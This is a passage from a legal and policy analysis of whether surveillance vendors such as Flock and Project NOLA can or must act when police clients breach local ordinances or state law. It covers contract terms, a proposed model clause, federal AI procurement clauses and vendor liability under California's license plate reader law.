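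In the summer of 2025, a vendor could reasonably have expected the council to lift the restriction within weeks. A vendor that left the alerts on for that reason would have been following a law that the council never passed. The proposal helps a little in interpreting the existing rule. Its sponsors wanted to authorize live alerts, which suggests they doubted that the 2022 ordinance already did. But council members may also rewrite a rule just to end an argument about it.

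California's plate reader law may change too. In June 2026 an Assembly committee took up a bill that the state Senate had passed 28–9. It would limit how long agencies keep plate data and have the state's Department of Justice audit agencies at random each year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1013* (2026).

### When a higher law conflicts with a local limit

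Under pre-emption, a state or national law displaces a conflicting lower-level law. The proposed New Orleans ordinance would have barred police from using face recognition data for immigration enforcement. Louisiana's legislature had outlawed "sanctuary city" policies, which limit local cooperation with immigration authorities, in 2024. A second law, Act 399, took effect in August 2025 and made it a felony for local officials to intentionally ignore or reject a formal request for cooperation from ICE or other immigration agencies.

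Rick Su, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told French that ICE could conceivably demand personal data from the city's live recognition system, and that refusing would be a felony. JP Morrell, a council member, planned to vote against the ordinance because he doubted its immigration limit could withstand the state law. Green said he was not concerned and trusted the police department.

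A 2012 agreement with the federal government, enforced by a court, also required New Orleans police to stay out of almost all immigration enforcement, and it overrode state law. In August 2025 the city and the state's attorney general were asking an appeals court to end the agreement. So whether an officer could lawfully refuse a request from ICE might depend on whether the agreement was still in force that day.

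Even if Act 399 displaced the immigration limit, it would not necessarily displace the city's other rules. A duty to answer ICE's requests does not obviously require the police to run live face recognition, so the city's ban on live alerts could stand. A law about formal requests also does not clearly cover a federal agent who texts a local officer for a favor. A vendor would have to determine which limit the higher law displaces and what kind of request triggers that law.

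A vendor cannot avoid the conflict by promising to refuse ICE's requests. Lagarde argued that a contract with Project NOLA would protect residents because he would refuse to run immigration searches. The ACLU of Louisiana replied that ICE could subpoena his data.

California law imposes a restriction that a city might prefer to drop. El Cajon's council passed a resolution in February 2025 supporting federal immigration law, but the resolution requires the city's police to follow state law. A vendor there could not rely on the council's evident sympathies to decide what the police may share.

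Constitutional law can also forbid a search that every local rule allows. A federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that an officer's warrantless search of a nationwide plate database violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches (Gougherty, *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows*, 2026). That October, a California judge held that warrantless searches of data from San Jose's network of more than 500 plate readers did not violate the state constitution (Menconi, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*, 2026). Civil liberties groups have appealed (Cedar News, *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss*, 2026). The judges applied different constitutions, and neither ruling binds courts across the country. A vendor that blocked every warrantless search because of the Oklahoma decision would be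 going well beyond settled law.

### Clear breach, disputed breach and lawful workaround

The answers to these questions sort cases into three groups:

1. **Clear breach.** The rule in force covers the conduct, no exception applies and no higher law displaces the rule.
2. **Disputed breach.** The wording supports more than one reading, or a higher law may displace the rule, and nobody with authority has decided the point.
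3. **Lawful workaround.** The rule as written leaves the route open, even if the result is one that its supporters wanted to prevent.

A breach should not count as disputed just because the agency denies it, or every breach could count as disputed. The agency should be able to tie its interpretation to the words of the rule and be willing to defend it in public. El Cajon did both. New Orleans police might have believed that the ordinance did not cover their Project NOLA cases, but nobody could test that belief while the department left those cases out of its reports to the council.

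California law forbids giving license plate data to federal agencies, and even El Cajon accepts this. If the logs are accurate, Southern California police clearly broke that law in May 2025 when they ran searches for federal immigration agencies. The Markup identified the Los Angeles police and the sheriff's departments of San Diego and Orange counties among those responsible. A vendor could apply the law here without a court's interpretation, but it would need to check the facts, since a log entry such as "hsinvest" can be misleading.

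El Cajon's sharing with police in other states is a disputed breach. California has the better argument, and Escondido and San Diego both stopped such sharing. But El Cajon has openly defended its practice with an argument from the law's text, and the case was still in court in October 2026. A final ruling would move the same conduct into one of the other groups.

Pittsburgh police can lawfully get around the city's facial recognition ban by searching a face database run by the state of Pennsylvania. The council passed the ban even though Ricky Burgess had warned about this workaround. If the database's vendor refused those searches, it would be imposing a restriction that the council had declined to adopt. In San Francisco, an officer who asked another agency to run the same search would clearly be breaking the city's law.

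## What the contract allows each side to do

Even when a breach is clear, a vendor needs a right to act on it, which usually comes from its contract with the city. The contract can require the vendor to intervene, let it choose, or forbid it to intervene.

Berkeley, California, argued over such terms in the spring of 2026. Its police wanted a single agreement with Flock to cover license plate readers, fixed cameras, drones and feeds from private cameras. A March meeting packet of the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), the city's civilian oversight body, contains the full draft agreement.

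### What Flock could do if Berkeley's police broke the rules

In section 3.2 of the draft, the city promises to use the service only in compliance with all applicable laws. Section 11.1 requires both sides to follow local, state and federal law, and it mentions ordinances. An officer who broke Berkeley's surveillance ordinance would therefore also put the city in breach of its contract with Flock. These two sections don't oblige Flock to do anything about it, though. Its options are in other parts of the agreement:

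| Step | Flock's position under the draft | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the city | Must, if it suspects unauthorized access to city data; otherwise may | 4.4 |
| Change the platform | May, including to comply with the law | 2.4 |
| Interrupt or suspend service | May, if the use is unlawful | 2.5, 2.6 |
| Give the city's data to an outside regulator | Cannot, without the city's consent or a legal requirement | 5.1, 5.3 |
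| Terminate | May, after a material breach that the city fails to fix in 30 days, or after a scandal | 7.2, 11.15 |

The draft gives Flock two overlapping powers to cut off service. Under section 2.5, Flock may interrupt service if the company "reasonably believes" someone is using it unlawfully. Flock must then make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore service once the problem is fixed. Section 2.6 lets Flock suspend one user or the whole city for illegal activity, with no duty to give notice and no deadline for restoring access. If the city caused the suspension, it gets no refund for the lost time.

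Flock would decide whether a breach had occurred. Section 2.5 requires a reasonable belief, but section 2.6 sets no standard of proof and gives the city no chance to respond before Flock acts. A city that disagreed would have to persuade Flock or go to court. In a disputed breach such as El Cajon's, Flock would be choosing between two readings of a state law, and the city would lose the service while the dispute continued.

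The main limit that Flock itself sets is what the draft calls the "Permitted Purpose," which serves as an acceptable use policy. Clients may use the service only to prevent and prosecute crime, conduct genuine investigations and gather evidence for law enforcement. This limit doesn't always match local law. School police in Buford, Georgia, searched for plates to check where students lived. Those searches probably fall outside the Permitted Purpose, though no law seems to have forbidden them. A California officer's search on behalf of ICE might fall within it, because immigration enforcement is a kind of law enforcement, even though the state forbids sharing the data. A vendor that checked searches only against its own list of permitted uses could miss the breaches that matter most to local lawmakers.

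Flock's duty to warn the city is also of limited use. Section 4.4 covers "unauthorized access" to the city's data, and police could argue that an officer with a valid password had authorized access, whatever the reason for the search. The warning also goes to "Customer," and the draft leaves the city's contact for notices blank. If the city named a police captain, Flock could meet its duty by warning the department that had broken the rule.

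Flock's customer in this agreement is the City of Berkeley, not its police department. The confidentiality terms stop Flock from passing the city's non-public data to third parties, but the City Council is part of the customer, so Flock could write to it about an illegal search. The terms would probably stop Flock from volunteering records of the search to the state's attorney general.

The draft has no audit clause. It doesn't require Flock to check searches against Berkeley's rules, and it gives the city no stated right to inspect how Flock handles the city's data. Section 9.1 gives Flock a reason not to check, because it excludes liability for any matter beyond the company's "actual knowledge or reasonable control," and Flock can more easily say it did not know about a violation if it never reads the logged reasons for searches.

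### The oversight board's objections

Berkeley's Police Accountability Board received the draft on March 10, less than 27 hours before it was due to meet. Eight days later it sent the council a letter, published in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). The board was mainly worried about misconduct by Flock. In July 2025, a Berkeley police audit had found that outside agencies had used Flock's statewide lookup feature to search the city's plate data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection).

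Section 2.4 lets Flock make any platform upgrade it considers necessary or useful, including to stay competitive or to comply with the law. The board described this as the contractual basis for the lookup settings that Flock had silently turned on in Mountain View and elsewhere, but the section probably gives Flock less power than that. Section 4.1 of the Berkeley draft forbids Flock to share the city's data unless the agreement provides for it or the city authorizes it in writing, so the power to upgrade would not clearly excuse opening the data to new agencies. Even a good legal argument would be of little help to a city that found out long afterwards, as Mountain View did.

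The board wanted Flock to get written consent before it activated, modified or expanded any feature that affected access to data. Councilmember Ben Bartlett's proposed terms, in the agenda packet of the Berkeley City Council (2026), would have gone further, requiring a council vote on every such change and turning all sharing off by default. Both proposals would have made unwanted sharing less likely, but they would also have slowed changes that protect the city. Under Bartlett's wording, a filter like the one Flock added for Illinois cameras would have had to wait for the council. Consent should be required for wider sharing, but there is little reason to require it before a vendor cuts off sharing that the law forbids.

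Section 9.1 caps Flock's total liability at the fees for the previous 12 months, which the board estimated at $65,000 to $80,000 for each program. The board objected that the cap would apply even if Flock carelessly misconfigured the system and let federal agencies in. Its letter doesn't mention that the draft exempts gross negligence and willful misconduct from the cap. The city would have to prove one of these to recover more, and a wrong setting that nobody noticed might count only as ordinary negligence.

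Flock had agreed to a separate penalty of $75,000 per violation for unauthorized sharing. In slides in the same agenda packet, the board objected that the payment would have been the city's only remedy, and that the penalty exempted sharing through the lookup tool and some access by federal task forces. Federal agencies have most often reached local data through these exempted routes. The board asked for $200,000 to $290,000 per violation, a range it said Flock had accepted in Oakland and Richmond.

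Bartlett proposed a penalty of $1 million per violation or $10,000 per affected record, whichever was greater, with each search counted as a separate violation. A hundred forbidden searches would have cost Flock at least $100 million, on a plate reader renewal worth at most $330,000 over two years. Any vendor would probably refuse those terms. Unlike the board's terms, Bartlett's also treated access gained through another agency as a violation. Flock would therefore have had to pay if a neighboring department searched Berkeley's cameras as a favor to ICE, which would have given the company a strong reason to stop such searches.

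The board also objected that the city had far fewer ways to end the contract than Flock. Under section 7.2, either side can terminate for a material breach, but only if the other fails to fix it within 30 days, and the draft doesn't define "material." The city can't terminate simply because it changes its mind. Section 11.15 lets Flock terminate if an indictment, scandal or similar event involving the city would tarnish Flock's reputation, but the city has no matching right if the event involves Flock.

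This imbalance was smaller than the board suggested. Section 11.17, which the letter does not mention, makes the city's payments depend on its budget and lets the city terminate on 30 days' notice, without a penalty, if the council stops funding the service. Berkeley's code also gives the council the right to cancel or suspend surveillance contracts, but the draft doesn't repeat that right, so Flock might have disputed it.

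Flock could also use the scandal clause to enforce local restrictions, though it would work poorly. If newspapers revealed that Berkeley's police were evading the city's own ordinance, Flock could end the contract without giving them time to fix the problem. But it could do so only once the evasion threatened its reputation, and by then the council would usually know about the evasion and could act itself.

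The board's nine amendments were almost entirely about restraining Flock. The board did ask for the city to review the access logs monthly, but no amendment would have required Flock to report or stop a breach by Berkeley's own police. The focus on Flock was understandable, since Mountain View's council had just voted unanimously to end its contract. But even if every amendment had been adopted, the engineer in the invented case would have had no instructions.

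### What the council decided

The Berkeley City Council had planned to vote in March, but public comment used up the meeting. It took up the matter again on May 7 and heard 156 speakers. According to its annotated agenda (Berkeley City Council, 2026), the council declined to sign the full agreement. Members voted 5–4 to extend the existing license plate reader contract for 12 months, at a cost of up to $200,000, and to open the rest of the package to competing bids. The city's negotiators were also to explore a penalty of $290,000 per violation.

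The council voted 8–1 to ask city staff to draft two further protections. One would add a clause on vendor violations and termination to the surveillance ordinance. The other would require a vendor to tell the city about any request it receives for the city's data, including subpoenas, as far as the law permits.

The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) reports that Brent Blackaby, who proposed the extension, said the cameras had helped police in more than 161 cases and contributed to 83 arrests. Mayor Adena Ishii voted against it because she did not trust Flock or the federal government, and doubted that legal safeguards would make federal authorities respect local law. Her point applies to any contract term, because a penalty can make a vendor more careful but cannot bind a federal agency that did not sign the contract.

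Flock's representative, Trevor Chandler, told the council that the company had changed its business model to "mandate compliance" and that California agencies could no longer share data outside the state. He dated most of the fixes to August 2025, but El Cajon's sharing list still included out-of-state agencies in January 2026. If Chandler's description was accurate by May, Flock had stopped waiting for its clients' consent and was enforcing the state's reading of a disputed law against all of them. A clause like section 2.4, which allows upgrades made to comply with the law, would support such a change, though El Cajon could reply that the law does not require it.

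### Terms written for one state

A contract can also commit the vendor to following a local rule. Braga reported in *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (2026) that Flock's contracts differ from state to state. In Connecticut, for example, Flock cannot share plate data for immigration enforcement.

A term like Connecticut's changes the vendor's position more than a general promise to obey the law does. Under the Berkeley draft, Flock may act if it reasonably believes that a use is unlawful. If Flock has itself promised not to share data for immigration enforcement, it breaks the contract by letting the data through, and it no longer has to work out whether a statute written for public agencies also applies to a private company. But officers can still type a false reason for a search, so enforcing the promise requires some way to check why they are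 searching.

According to *How opposition to Flock cameras took flight in CT* (Pazniokas, 2026), the Connecticut towns of South Windsor, Windsor, Killingworth, Ledyard, Milford and Newtown chose to end or suspend their use of plate readers in 2026.

### "Any lawful use" and the federal draft

Some government buyers want vendors to have less say over how they use AI systems. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a system for any legal purpose, even one the vendor's own policy forbids. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, released *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft clause of this kind for AI contracts.

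The draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused a request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies," though the vendor would not have had to retrain its model. The clause would have overridden any of the vendor's standard terms that conflicted with it, but an agency and a vendor could have agreed on different license terms for a particular order.

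The draft could have applied to city police as well. It defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through the GSA, and state and local agencies can buy some products that way, including software.

If the police in the invented case had bought their face recognition software under this draft, the license would not have covered live recognition, because the council's ban makes that use unlawful for the department. A vendor that switched off live recognition would be applying the ban rather than its own discretionary policy. The draft would have forbidden a refusal based only on the vendor's own rules, which is the kind of refusal at issue in Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon.

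An "any lawful use" clause removes the vendor's own rules without authorizing anyone to break the law. But the GSA draft would have made it hard for a vendor to act on a breach, because it did not specify who decides whether a use is lawful. A vendor that refused a request and turned out to be wrong about the law would have broken its contract. Complying would usually have caused less immediate trouble, so most vendors would probably have accepted the agency's word.

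The draft would also have made breaches harder to find. It counted logs as government data, which the vendor could use only to perform the contract, provide support or serve other purposes the contracting officer approved. It also required "eyes off" handling, meaning the vendor's employees could look at the data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. These are sensible protections against a company that wants to exploit its client's records, but they would also have kept an employee from reading the logs to check whether an agency was obeying a surveillance ordinance.

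After heavy criticism from industry, the GSA proposed a much narrower version on June 17. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the new version covers only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and only when they process government data. It excludes models built into common products such as word processors. The government must also give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it can make the vendor pay the costs of terminating a contract for bias.

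The proposed revision removes the license for any lawful purpose. *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, quotes the replacement, which limits the license to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to the product's "commercially available features." A vendor could therefore have more room to sell a product with its usual limits, unless the order calls for something else. The vendor must report known violations of the clause within 72 hours, but this requirement covers violations of duties such as protecting data, not an agency's breach of local law. The revision was still a proposal when comments closed on August 3, 2026.

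### A model clause on suspected breaches of local law

A city that wants its vendor's help needs contract terms that the Berkeley draft lacked and that would still work alongside an "any lawful use" clause. The wording below, with the reason for each choice, is a starting point for a city attorney.

> 1. The city shall list in a schedule every law and council-approved policy that limits its use of the service, and update the list within ten days of any change.

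A vendor with thousands of clients cannot be expected to research each client's rules. The list of rules should include policies, because the strictest rule may be in a policy, as it is in Mountain View. If the city's lawyers disagree about what a rule covers, they will have to settle the question before the vendor faces it.

> 2. Each month, the vendor shall check the audit log against the listed rules. If it finds specific evidence of a breach, it shall notify the police chief, the city attorney and the city clerk in writing within 72 hours. The clerk shall forward the notice to the council.

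The monthly checks follow the Berkeley board's recommendation, but the vendor looks first, since it already holds the records. Software could do most of the reading, which would limit how much sensitive data employees see. Where the law forbids immigration searches, "ICE" as the stated reason for a search would count as specific evidence, but "inv" would not. The 72-hour deadline matches the one in a Berkeley police policy for telling city leaders that a federal agency has received camera data. Sending the notice to three offices keeps a department from hiding it, and because all three belong to the vendor's client, the notice doesn't breach confidentiality.

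> 3. The city attorney shall reply within ten days. If the reply shows that the rule's wording or an exception permits the use, the vendor shall leave the service on unless the council or a court decides otherwise. The city shall publish the reply, except for details that would harm an investigation.

This takes the decision about the law away from the vendor. It also gives officers a chance to correct the facts, as the Riverside sheriff's office did over its "hsinvest" searches. A city attorney may be too willing to defend the police. The main safeguard is publishing the interpretation so that others can challenge it, as the state did with El Cajon's.

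> 4. If the city attorney confirms the breach or does not reply in time, the vendor shall block the forbidden use and as little else as possible, until the city attorney certifies that the breach has ended.

Here the vendor is required to act, while the Berkeley draft only allows it to. A company that can choose whether to act will be tempted to overlook breaches by its largest clients, and an agency can hardly accuse it of meddling for doing what the contract requires. The block has to be narrow because officers use the same system for lawful work. Flock could lock out one user or filter one type of search and leave the stolen-car alerts running.

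> 5. If a listed rule bans a function outright, the vendor may block that function at once. The vendor shall lift the block if the police chief certifies in writing that an exception in the rule applies.

Ten days is a long time to leave a banned live recognition system running, but some bans have emergency exceptions, such as Austin's for imminent threats, and an officer looking for a kidnapped child should not have to argue with the vendor's support staff. A chief could certify falsely, but the council would then have a signed statement to investigate, which New Orleans did not have.

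> 6. The vendor shall not begin or expand any sharing of the city's data without the council's written consent. To comply with a listed rule, it may reduce sharing without consent, but it shall tell the city the same day.

The difference in treatment is deliberate. A city can quickly reverse a filter that blocks too much, but no one can undo accidental sharing once another agency has copied the data.

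> 7. The vendor shall pay the city a fixed sum for each monthly check it fails to make and each notice it fails to send. The general cap on liability does not apply to these payments. The vendor owes nothing for a notice or block made in good faith, and the city shall not terminate the contract because of one.

If the vendor owed nothing for missed checks, it could avoid sending notices by never reading the log. The payment should exceed what the vendor saves by skipping the checks, but it can be well below Bartlett's $1 million, which would probably deter bidders or lead them to report every ambiguous search. The protection for good faith matters because the vendor would be reporting on the people who use its product every day and recommend whether to renew it. Even so, no clause can fully prevent a city from punishing the vendor by letting the contract expire.

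> 8. This clause gives the vendor no right to enforce its own acceptable use policy.

A vendor may have good reasons for its own limits, and a city can agree to them elsewhere in the contract. If this clause leaves them out, police who receive a notice know it concerns a rule their own lawmakers made. The clause also doesn't conflict with an "any lawful use" term, because it lets the vendor block only what the law already forbids.

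## When a vendor is liable for its client's breach

A contract between a city and its vendor sets out what they owe each other, but a driver whose movements an officer illegally looked up is not a party to it. If the driver can sue the vendor, the vendor has a reason to stop such searches whatever its contract requires. The driver's chances are best where a statute places duties on the vendor itself, as California's plate reader law does.

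### What California requires of vendors

Senate Bill 34, the 2015 law in dispute in El Cajon, covers private companies as well as police. It applies to any "operator" of a license plate reader system, which Manatt explains can include a company that runs a parking garage. Flock appears to qualify too. It owns the cameras, runs the servers and controls the search software, according to the *Class Action Complaint for Damages* that the law firm Gibbs Mura filed for two drivers in February 2026. A city that decides who may search its cameras could also be an operator.

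Under the sections that the complaint cites, an operator must:

- keep reasonable safeguards against unauthorized access, use and disclosure;
- post a privacy policy explaining who may use the system and why, how the operator will monitor compliance with privacy law, and when it shares and deletes data;
- record the date and time of each search, the data searched, the person searching and the purpose;
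- require that people use the data only for the purposes in its policy.

The last duty nearly requires vendors to enforce rules against their clients. But whether a search is allowed depends on the operator's own policy, so a company that authorizes police use in general has less to enforce than one that excludes immigration searches. The policy must also be consistent with respect for privacy and civil liberties, and a court might use that requirement to reject a policy that permits almost anything.

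The rule against sending plate data to federal agencies is in a different section, which binds a "public agency," and Flock isn't one. The drivers assert in their complaint that Flock may not share the data either, but the wording they quote doesn't clearly support this, and Manatt notes that the law does not restrict how a private company collects or uses plate data. The drivers have a better argument under the duty to keep data secure. If a California police department has no power to open its data to ICE, a search by ICE is arguably unauthorized access, which Flock had to take reasonable steps to prevent, even when the department approved the search.

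### Who can sue, and what counts as harm

Section 1798.90.54 of the California Civil Code lets an individual "harmed by a violation" sue a person who "knowingly caused the harm." The court may award legal fees and actual damages, with a minimum of $2,500. It may add punitive damages if the defendant willfully or recklessly disregarded the law. McGuireWoods notes in *California's Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* (2026) that drivers don't have to give a company the chance to fix the problem before suing.

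The right to sue went largely unused until February 2026, when a state appeals court decided *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*. The court held that a garage harmed drivers when it recorded their license plates without the required policy, because it violated their right to know how it used their data. Lawyers then brought class actions against malls, hotels, grocery chains and other businesses with cameras.

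In July another panel ruled for the defendant in *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*. The company had more than nine billion plate images in its system, but it had posted a policy, and only Mata's own lawyers had looked at his records, with his permission. A "subjective belief" that a company has invaded someone's privacy is not enough to sue, according to the summary in California Courts Newsroom's *Plaintiffs Must Show Actual Harm Under California's License Plate Scanner Law* (2026).

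The *Mata* court relied partly on the statute's examples of harm, which include unauthorized access and security breaches. It also relied on legislative reports describing people harmed by the misuse or disclosure of their data, as Coblentz's *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the State's ALPR Law* (2026) explains. Under this reasoning, a driver who objects only to being photographed has no claim, while one whose records a federal agent opened has a stronger case. Many drivers suing Flock are probably between these two positions, because they can show that outside agencies were able to search a database containing their plates but not that anyone searched for their car.

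Only the search records could settle that, and the city of Mountain View reports that Flock kept none for the months of nationwide access. If so, Flock may have broken its duty to keep records and thereby made itself harder to sue over the searches.

### The class actions against Flock

Flock had faced 23 suits in federal court by August 2026, most filed that year (Law Street Media, *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*). The law firm Gibbs Mura sued Flock in a San Francisco state court for Daniel Javorsky and Anthony Mayor, and the case moved to federal court in March (Daily Journal, *Privacy claims target nationwide access to California surveillance network*, 2026). In June federal judge Vince Chhabria picked two other firms, Bursor & Fisher and Edelson, to lead a consolidated class action, over Gibbs Mura's objection (Daily Journal, *Judge picks Bursor, Edelson to lead Flock privacy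 litigation*, 2026). On November 25 Gibbs Mura filed a new suit in Alameda County for Javorsky and four other drivers (Richards, *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*, 2026).

The reported rulings in the federal case have concerned procedure, and the Alameda case had produced no settlement by December 3.

Many of the allegations are about Flock's own conduct. The new suit alleges that police in Mountain View, Los Altos and Ventura County found the national lookup tool switched on without their approval. Agencies outside California searched the San Francisco police database more than 1.6 million times between August 2024 and February 2025. The February complaint also alleges that at least one federal agency searched Los Altos's data even after the city's police had set the system to exclude federal and out-of-state agencies. If these accounts are accurate,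 a court could hold Flock liable without deciding whether a vendor is liable for its clients' breaches.

A search by the California Highway Patrol is a much better test of that question. Courthouse News' *California drivers accuse Flock Safety of sharing data* reported the drivers' claim that in April 2025 the Highway Patrol searched, on ICE's behalf, the databases of 845 California agencies that had sharing agreements with it. Those agencies could lawfully share with the Highway Patrol, and Flock ran a search that its client requested. A simple filter would have stopped the search if the officer typed "ICE" as the reason, but it is hard to name a reasonable safeguard that would have caught it if the officer gave an ordinary criminal reason.

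The February complaint put all its claims under the plate reader law into one count. The Alameda suit has three separate counts, on security, the privacy policy and search records, which better match an operator's duties. Bursor & Fisher (2026) similarly describes the consolidated case as one about sharing data "without a compliant privacy policy." The Alameda plaintiffs also bring claims for negligence, intrusion, unfair competition and invasion of privacy under the state constitution. Two of them say they have changed how they travel, and one no longer drives to protests. These details may help them under *Mata*, though that court did not consider this kind of harm.

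Flock told Courthouse News that it would "vigorously defend itself" and declined to discuss specifics. Outside court, it has stressed that its clients control sharing. In a December 2025 Politico interview quoted in the February complaint, Flock's chief executive said the company had "built a product that allows communities to put safeguards into the product." That argument is reasonable for El Cajon, whose police chose to share with other states. Flock could add that it did not "knowingly" cause harm there while the law's meaning was in dispute. The argument about client control is weak for Mountain View, because Flock's setting bypassed safeguards the city had chosen.

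### What 1,000 residents could claim

Suppose that 1,000 residents of a California city can each prove that a federal agent looked up their car, and that the vendor knowingly let it happen. At the statutory minimum, they could receive:

1,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 million

The vendor's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, say $80,000, the top of the Berkeley oversight board's estimate for one program. The residents' claim is about 31 times as large, and the cap doesn't reduce it because the residents never agreed to the contract.

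The cap limits what the city can recover from the vendor. If the residents sued the city instead and won the same amount, the city might recover $80,000 and have to pay the other $2.42 million itself. Some drivers do sue cities: Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moore v. City and County of San Francisco* describes a December 2025 case in which a driver sued San Francisco and its police over their use of Flock cameras, partly under the plate reader law, though he sought a court order rather than damages. Under a contract like Berkeley's draft, which lifts the cap for willful misconduct, a city could recover more by proving that the vendor acted knowingly.

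The award could be much smaller if few residents can prove that someone looked up their car. If only 50 of the 1,000 could, the total would be $125,000. The judge also has discretion, since the statute provides only that a court "may award" these sums. But the Alameda plaintiffs want $2,500 for each violation, whereas Manatt describes the minimum as per person. If an agent had illegally searched for each of the 1,000 residents ten times, counting by violation would raise the total from $2.5 million to $25 million.

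### Helping a client break the law

Most states have no law like California's, and most surveillance ordinances bind only the agency. A resident in those states would usually have to argue that the vendor shares responsibility for what the police did.

One route to liability is Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who uses state or local authority to violate their federal rights. Private parties can be liable if they willfully take part in joint action with officials. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Dennis v. Sparks* (1980) to people accused of bribing a judge.

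Breaching a city ordinance does not by itself violate a federal right, so police could ignore a facial recognition ban for years without giving anyone a claim under Section 1983. A resident would have to show that the search also violated the Constitution, and courts disagree about that. A federal judge in Oklahoma ruled against a warrantless license plate search in 2026, but a federal court in Virginia ruled for the city of Norfolk the same year, Law Street Media reported. The headline of Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) describes such challenges as facing "long odds." The Norfolk plaintiffs sued the city, its police department and its police chief, but not Flock, the camera vendor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

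Even if there was a constitutional violation, the resident would need to connect the vendor to it. That would be fairly easy with Project NOLA, which ran the watchlist and sent the alerts itself, while the manufacturer of its cameras did neither. Flock's role is less clear because it hosts the data and runs each search automatically, which a court might regard as ordinary service to a client. An employee who loaded a list of wanted people into a banned live system at an officer's request would be participating much more directly.

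A resident could also sue the vendor for aiding and abetting. In California, a person who knows that someone else is committing a wrong and gives substantial help can share liability for it. The resident would have to show that the vendor actually knew of the particular wrong, not just that clients sometimes misuse its product. The Alameda suit doesn't include an aiding and abetting claim. The lawyers may have preferred claims based on Flock's own duties because these don't require proof of what the company knew about each officer's search.

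The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability in a case about surveillance abroad. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, accused Cisco of developing technology that helped the Chinese government identify and arrest them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets federal courts hear certain claims by foreigners over violations of international law. One plaintiff also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived much of it in 2023.

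In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, decided on June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms under the Alien Tort Statute, because only Congress can do that. Without such claims, no one can be liable under that statute for helping someone commit the violation. The Torture Victim Protection Act allows lawsuits only against a person who "subjects" another to torture. The Court held that this word does not cover people who merely assist a torturer, and that Congress would have mentioned aiding and abetting if it had meant to include it. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson dissented at least in part.

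The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* concludes that the Court has "largely closed that door" to suits over abuses by foreign governments. The ruling doesn't affect California's plate reader law or state rules on aiding a wrong. It could still affect domestic suits under Section 1983, which, like the torture law, doesn't mention aiding and abetting. Section 1983 is worded slightly more broadly because it also covers anyone who "causes" a person to lose a right, but vendors can now cite *Cisco* against any attempt to extend a federal statute to cover assistance.

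### When a vendor can say it was following orders

If a resident does have a claim, the vendor may reply that it was only doing what the government hired it to do. This defense goes back to *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), in which a landowner sued a company whose work on the Missouri River for the federal government had washed away part of his land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because Congress had validly authorized the work and the company had simply carried it out.

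A contractor can share the government's immunity when its act is treated as the government's own. This reasoning fails if the government never authorized the act or had no power to. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had hired an advertising agency to send recruiting texts to people who had agreed to receive them. Gomez said he had not agreed, and sued the agency under a federal law on unwanted calls and texts. The Supreme Court refused the agency the government's immunity because Gomez alleged that it had broken both federal law and the Navy's explicit instructions.

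In February 2026 the Court made the defense less valuable, even for contractors who may qualify for it. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee at an immigration detention center in Colorado, had accused its operator, GEO Group, of making detainees work without pay under threat of solitary confinement. GEO did not dispute that it created the labor policies, according to Litigation Conferences' *SCOTUS Rejects Contractor Immunity Sought by Prison Company*, but it argued that its federal contract protected it from being sued. The Court disagreed, and Justice Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* provides "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit," as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). A contractor denied the defense before trial therefore has to wait until the case is over to appeal, and in the meantime may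 have to hand over internal records and pay for a full trial.

These cases all concern federal contractors, and a company working for a city cannot assume that the same defense applies. If it does apply, it will be weakest when the client is evading its own rules. A police captain can't override a city council's ban on live recognition, so a captain's request to turn it on doesn't give the vendor the city's permission. The vendor would be in a much better position with a written opinion from the city attorney that an exception applied, which the reply procedure in the model clause would provide.

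Illinois protects contractors more directly. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get consent before they collect face or fingerprint data, and lets people sue those that don't. But the act does not apply to contractors of a state or local agency "when working for" that agency. A vendor that runs face searches for an Illinois police department can therefore usually avoid liability under the act, although it could owe large damages for running the same searches for a shop.

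The Illinois exemption does not expressly require the agency to obey its own rules. A resident could argue that a vendor is not "working for" a city when it helps an officer do what the city has banned, but the vendor could answer that the officer was still on duty and the city was still paying. The exemption covers only work for state and local agencies, so a company working for ICE would have to rely on a defense like *Yearsley*'s. California's plate reader law, by contrast, imposes duties on private operators even when their clients are police. Legislators who want vendors to enforce local rules should at least not exempt them from the consequences of ignoring those rules.

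### Settlements that restrict whom a vendor may serve

Lawsuits can also change what a vendor sells. The ACLU sued Clearview AI under the Illinois act in 2020, and they settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its face database. It also agreed not to sell access to any Illinois body, including state and local police, for five years, a restriction due to expire in May 2027.

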